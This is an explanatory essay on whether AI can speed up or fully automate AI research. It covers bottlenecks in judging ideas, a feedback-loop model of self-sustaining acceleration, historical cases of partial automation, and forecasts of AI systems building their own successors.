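People still choose most of the questions in AI research. DeBardeleben expects selection and validation to become the bottlenecks in science once reasoning is cheap, because agents will propose far more than anyone can test or check. Ranking proposals individually can also hide a mistake they all share. He cites an AI system that generated scientific ideas by linking concepts for up to 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, it was still adding new concepts but no longer moving farther from its starting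 point.

DeBardeleben raises a serious objection to his own argument: selecting and validating ideas also take reasoning, so capable agents should make those steps easier too. He answers that reasoning cannot replace a measurement that nobody has made. In AI research, the missing measurement is often the result of a large training run. This limits AI research less than fields that need physical experiments, and DeBardeleben expects the change to come early in coding and algorithm design. But a person or an AI system still has to decide how to use the compute.

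Anthropic argues that a lack of judgment may limit AI less than people expect. Ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. The company also thinks research taste may be one more skill that models lack at first and later acquire, like explaining why a joke is funny.

Its main evidence is that newer models more often proposed a better next step when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. The researchers in that test were investigating problems such as a training run that kept crashing or a model that scored badly on a benchmark. Choosing the next step in such an investigation takes judgment, but much less than deciding which line of research deserves a large part of the company's compute for a year. A model that is good at choosing next steps may still be poor at choosing lines of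 research, and researchers would need years of results to measure how well it does that.

Anthropic also reports that Claude succeeded at 76 percent of the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. People set the tasks, and another copy of Claude graded the results. Outside evidence is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with people's, and another that found AI systems doing research had weaknesses in both taste and execution.

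### The strength of the feedback loop

Better models help researchers improve algorithms, and better algorithms produce better models. Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether this loop is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating even if a company added no staff or chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and in their model it requires

a × b × c > 1

- a is the return to research. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while the staff and compute for research also roughly tripled, so they set a to 1.
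- b is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point of model capability. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number.
- c is the number of points a model gains when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. They estimate 6.5, which works out at 4.5 points for each doubling of efficiency.

With those values, b must be more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent per point, for progress to speed up. If algorithms double in efficiency and the next model gains 4.5 points, research effort nearly doubles at 15 percent per point. That is about enough for the next doubling in efficiency to take as long as the last, even though the easier improvements are gone. If each point adds more than 15 percent, every doubling arrives sooner than the one before.

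To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave researchers no help at the time of the first model and made them four times as productive by the time of the second. The fourfold figure was the median answer in Anthropic's staff survey. That is a gain of about 9 percent per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by only about half, so the next doubling takes longer unless the company also adds people or chips. A rate of 15 percent per point would have required a productivity gain of more than ninefold.

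The survey answer is probably too high, so the true average may be below 9 percent. But an average doesn't show change over time, and AI probably helps researchers more now than it did in early 2025 because the models are better. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

The threshold is at least as uncertain as the 9 percent. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate in which algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. If research inputs still tripled, that would raise a to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to roughly 7 percent, which the observed 9 percent would exceed. In a note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

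The estimate also leaves out the revenue that better models bring in. That revenue pays for more chips, so a company could keep accelerating even if the software loop alone were too weak. Electricity shortages and local opposition to data centres could slow this down. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects.

### Two claims about automation

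Some people use the growth of coding agents to argue that automated coding speeds up AI research, and others to argue that AI will soon automate all of that research. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger.

METR's estimate for Anthropic directly supports a speed-up from coding agents, and many of the historical cases are relevant because in each a machine took over part of the work. Engineers who already specialised in motion sensing published 9 percent more after the Kinect removed the need for much of their programming. Searches for mathematical objects gained far more because a computer could do almost all the work once somebody had stated the problem. Drug screening shows that a step can become very cheap without making the final product cheaper. Given these cases, a real but limited speed-up from coding agents would be unsurprising, and a larger one is plausible where a computer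 can score the result.

Past cases are much less informative about full automation, because sequencing machines did not design better sequencing machines and screening robots did not invent better disease models. Neural architecture search, the closest precedent within AI, automated one design task, while people went on to invent the transformer. Mathematics in 2026 is a more encouraging precedent for full automation, since agents found and checked difficult proofs with little human help, although people had posed most of the problems.

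The failure of candidate genes, which geneticists chose by guessing, also suggests that the need for expert judgment may not be a permanent barrier. But the mass search that replaced those guesses worked because larger samples made the measurements more accurate. Agents that run more small experiments will not get the same benefit if the results don't carry over to large models.

Even full automation might not make progress keep accelerating. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. In Cunningham and colleagues' models, an explosion follows only if the feedback from AI improving AI outweighs the growing difficulty of new discoveries and the shortage of other inputs. Progress could also speed up mainly on tasks that a computer can check, such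 as coding and mathematics, while models improve more slowly at everything else.

Forecasters disagree about how soon any of this might happen. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. A small METR study in August 2025 asked forecasters about a different event, whether the growth rate of effective compute (the combined effect of more chips and better algorithms) would triple by 2029. The median expert gave it a 20 percent chance, and the median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good record of predictions, gave it 8 percent. The METR forecasts predate most of the growth in coding agents.
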